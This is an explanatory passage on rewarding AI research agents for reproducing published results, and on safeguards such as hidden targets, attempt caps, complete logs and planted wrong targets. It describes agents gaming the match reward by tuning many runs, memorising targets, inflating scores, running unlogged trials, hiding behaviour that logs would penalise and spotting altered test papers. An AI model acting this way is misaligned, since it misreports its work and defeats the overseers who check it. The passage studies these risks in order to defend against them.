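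Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers rechecked every claim that a result was false. This protects the original authors from careless accusations. But if the organisers did not recheck successful reproductions as thoroughly, mistakes that favoured the published number were more likely to survive, just as they were when physicists looked harder for errors in measurements that disagreed with the published value.

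### Hiding the target from the agent

An agent that can't see the target can't tell which of its fifty runs matches it, so its best policy is to report its best estimate, and careful work becomes worth the effort. In the invented paper, the mean of ten runs falls within the tolerance of a correct target 89 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for a single run. *ReplicationBench (2025)* hides the published values of astrophysics papers from the agents it tests.

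The agent may still remember the number from its training. Kohler and colleagues looked into this with ten papers from the *Economic Journal*, five published before their models' knowledge cutoff in August 2025 and five published after it. New papers are the safest targets, but only until the next model trains on them.

Training with a match reward can also teach the model a hidden number. Suppose one of eight attempts happens to report 84.0 and earns the reward. Training makes that answer more likely the next time the same paper comes up, and after enough repetitions the model may give it without doing the work. Using each paper only once would limit this but would require a large supply of papers.

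Hidden targets can also be wrong. One reading of the older analysis of reproduced scores is that published scores tend to be too high. If so, an agent rewarded for matching them would benefit from always choosing whichever option gives a higher score, such as the looser metric or the best saved version of a model. It could learn to inflate its results without seeing the targets.

### Limiting tries and keeping logs

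A cap on attempts makes a match more informative. With five tries, a tuner in the invented example matches the wrong target 27 per cent of the time and a correct one 91 per cent. A match is therefore 3.4 times as likely when the target is correct, whereas with up to fifty tries it is equally likely either way. But with five tries the tuner fails to match 9 per cent of correct targets, and an agent that wastes tries on broken software will miss more.

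A try is also hard to define. Two of the seven changes in the invented paper, dropping disputed questions and loosening the metric, need only a new calculation on saved answers, so a cap on training runs would not prevent them. An agent can also test options in small trial runs before it starts a full one. Such trials are often good practice, so a rule against them would hamper honest work too. Salunkhe and colleagues found them in 45 of 73 successful runs and 148 of 299 failed ones.

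Complete logs reveal tuning that a cap misses, and they are easier to get from agents than from physicists. Historians had to rely on the notebooks that Millikan happened to keep, but software can record everything an agent runs. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide for agents in the conference challenge, tells them to run experiments through a program that saves the exact command, scripts, output and time taken. They must also publish their working files.

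Such a log is complete only if the agent does all its work through the recording program. An agent could try twenty seeds outside that program and record only the twenty-first. To prevent this, the developer has to record the whole computer environment using a system the agent can't control.

Most developers don't publish records that would allow a check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found that developers had released the code for 83 per cent of them, but the random seeds or records of runs for only 38 per cent. A reader who has only the final code can't count the failed attempts.

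Somebody also has to read the logs. The organisers of the conference challenge promised to review the winners' logbooks themselves, which is practical for a few winners but not for the thousands of attempts in a training run. The automated auditor in RECLAIM agreed with human graders fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.82 out of 1. This score combines the share of its passes that were right with the share of true successes it found. Using such an auditor to set the reward would sometimes reward bad work, and training could make those cases more common. The auditor also recalculates scores from saved outputs without repeating the experiment, so a result from a lucky random seed can pass unless the auditor also counts earlier runs.

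Penalising an agent for behaviour found in its logs could teach it to hide that behaviour. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training gives a model a reason to hide its intentions. It also warned that if later models show much less misconduct, they may only be better at avoiding detection. It is therefore safer to use logs to check training independently than to make them part of the reward.

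### Planting wrong targets

Developers can reward honest disagreement by including some papers in the training tasks that have been altered so that the published number does not reproduce. On those papers, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reporting that the number does not reproduce and 0 for matching it. On the others, it still gets 1 for a match. The agent isn't told which papers are altered.

With the figures used above, an agent that averages ten runs and reports the result earns about 0.79 on a correct target and 0.90 on an altered one. An agent that tunes for up to fifty runs earns 0.97 on a correct target but about −0.11 on an altered one, mostly because of the deduction for computing. Averaging becomes the better policy once more than about 16 per cent of the targets are altered. That share depends on how much is deducted for each run and how large the alterations are. Planting altered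 targets rewards an agent for finding out whether a number is right, which none of the other three safeguards does directly.

The method works only if the agent can't recognise an altered paper in some other way. A changed number may conflict with a graph, a percentage in the abstract or the agent's memory of the original. Training could then teach the agent to look for signs of editing and to tune its results whenever it finds none. This is a realistic concern, because METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment.

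Planted errors also differ from the mistakes that authors make. A developer can shift a number at random, but an author who reports the best of many runs makes the result look better than it is, and the paper's graphs and text agree with the inflated number. To imitate this, developers could rerun the original experiment with many seeds, take the best result and rewrite the whole paper to match. They would also need to rerun the supposedly correct papers, because the agent would still be rewarded for matching a wrong number if any of those contained an unnoticed error.
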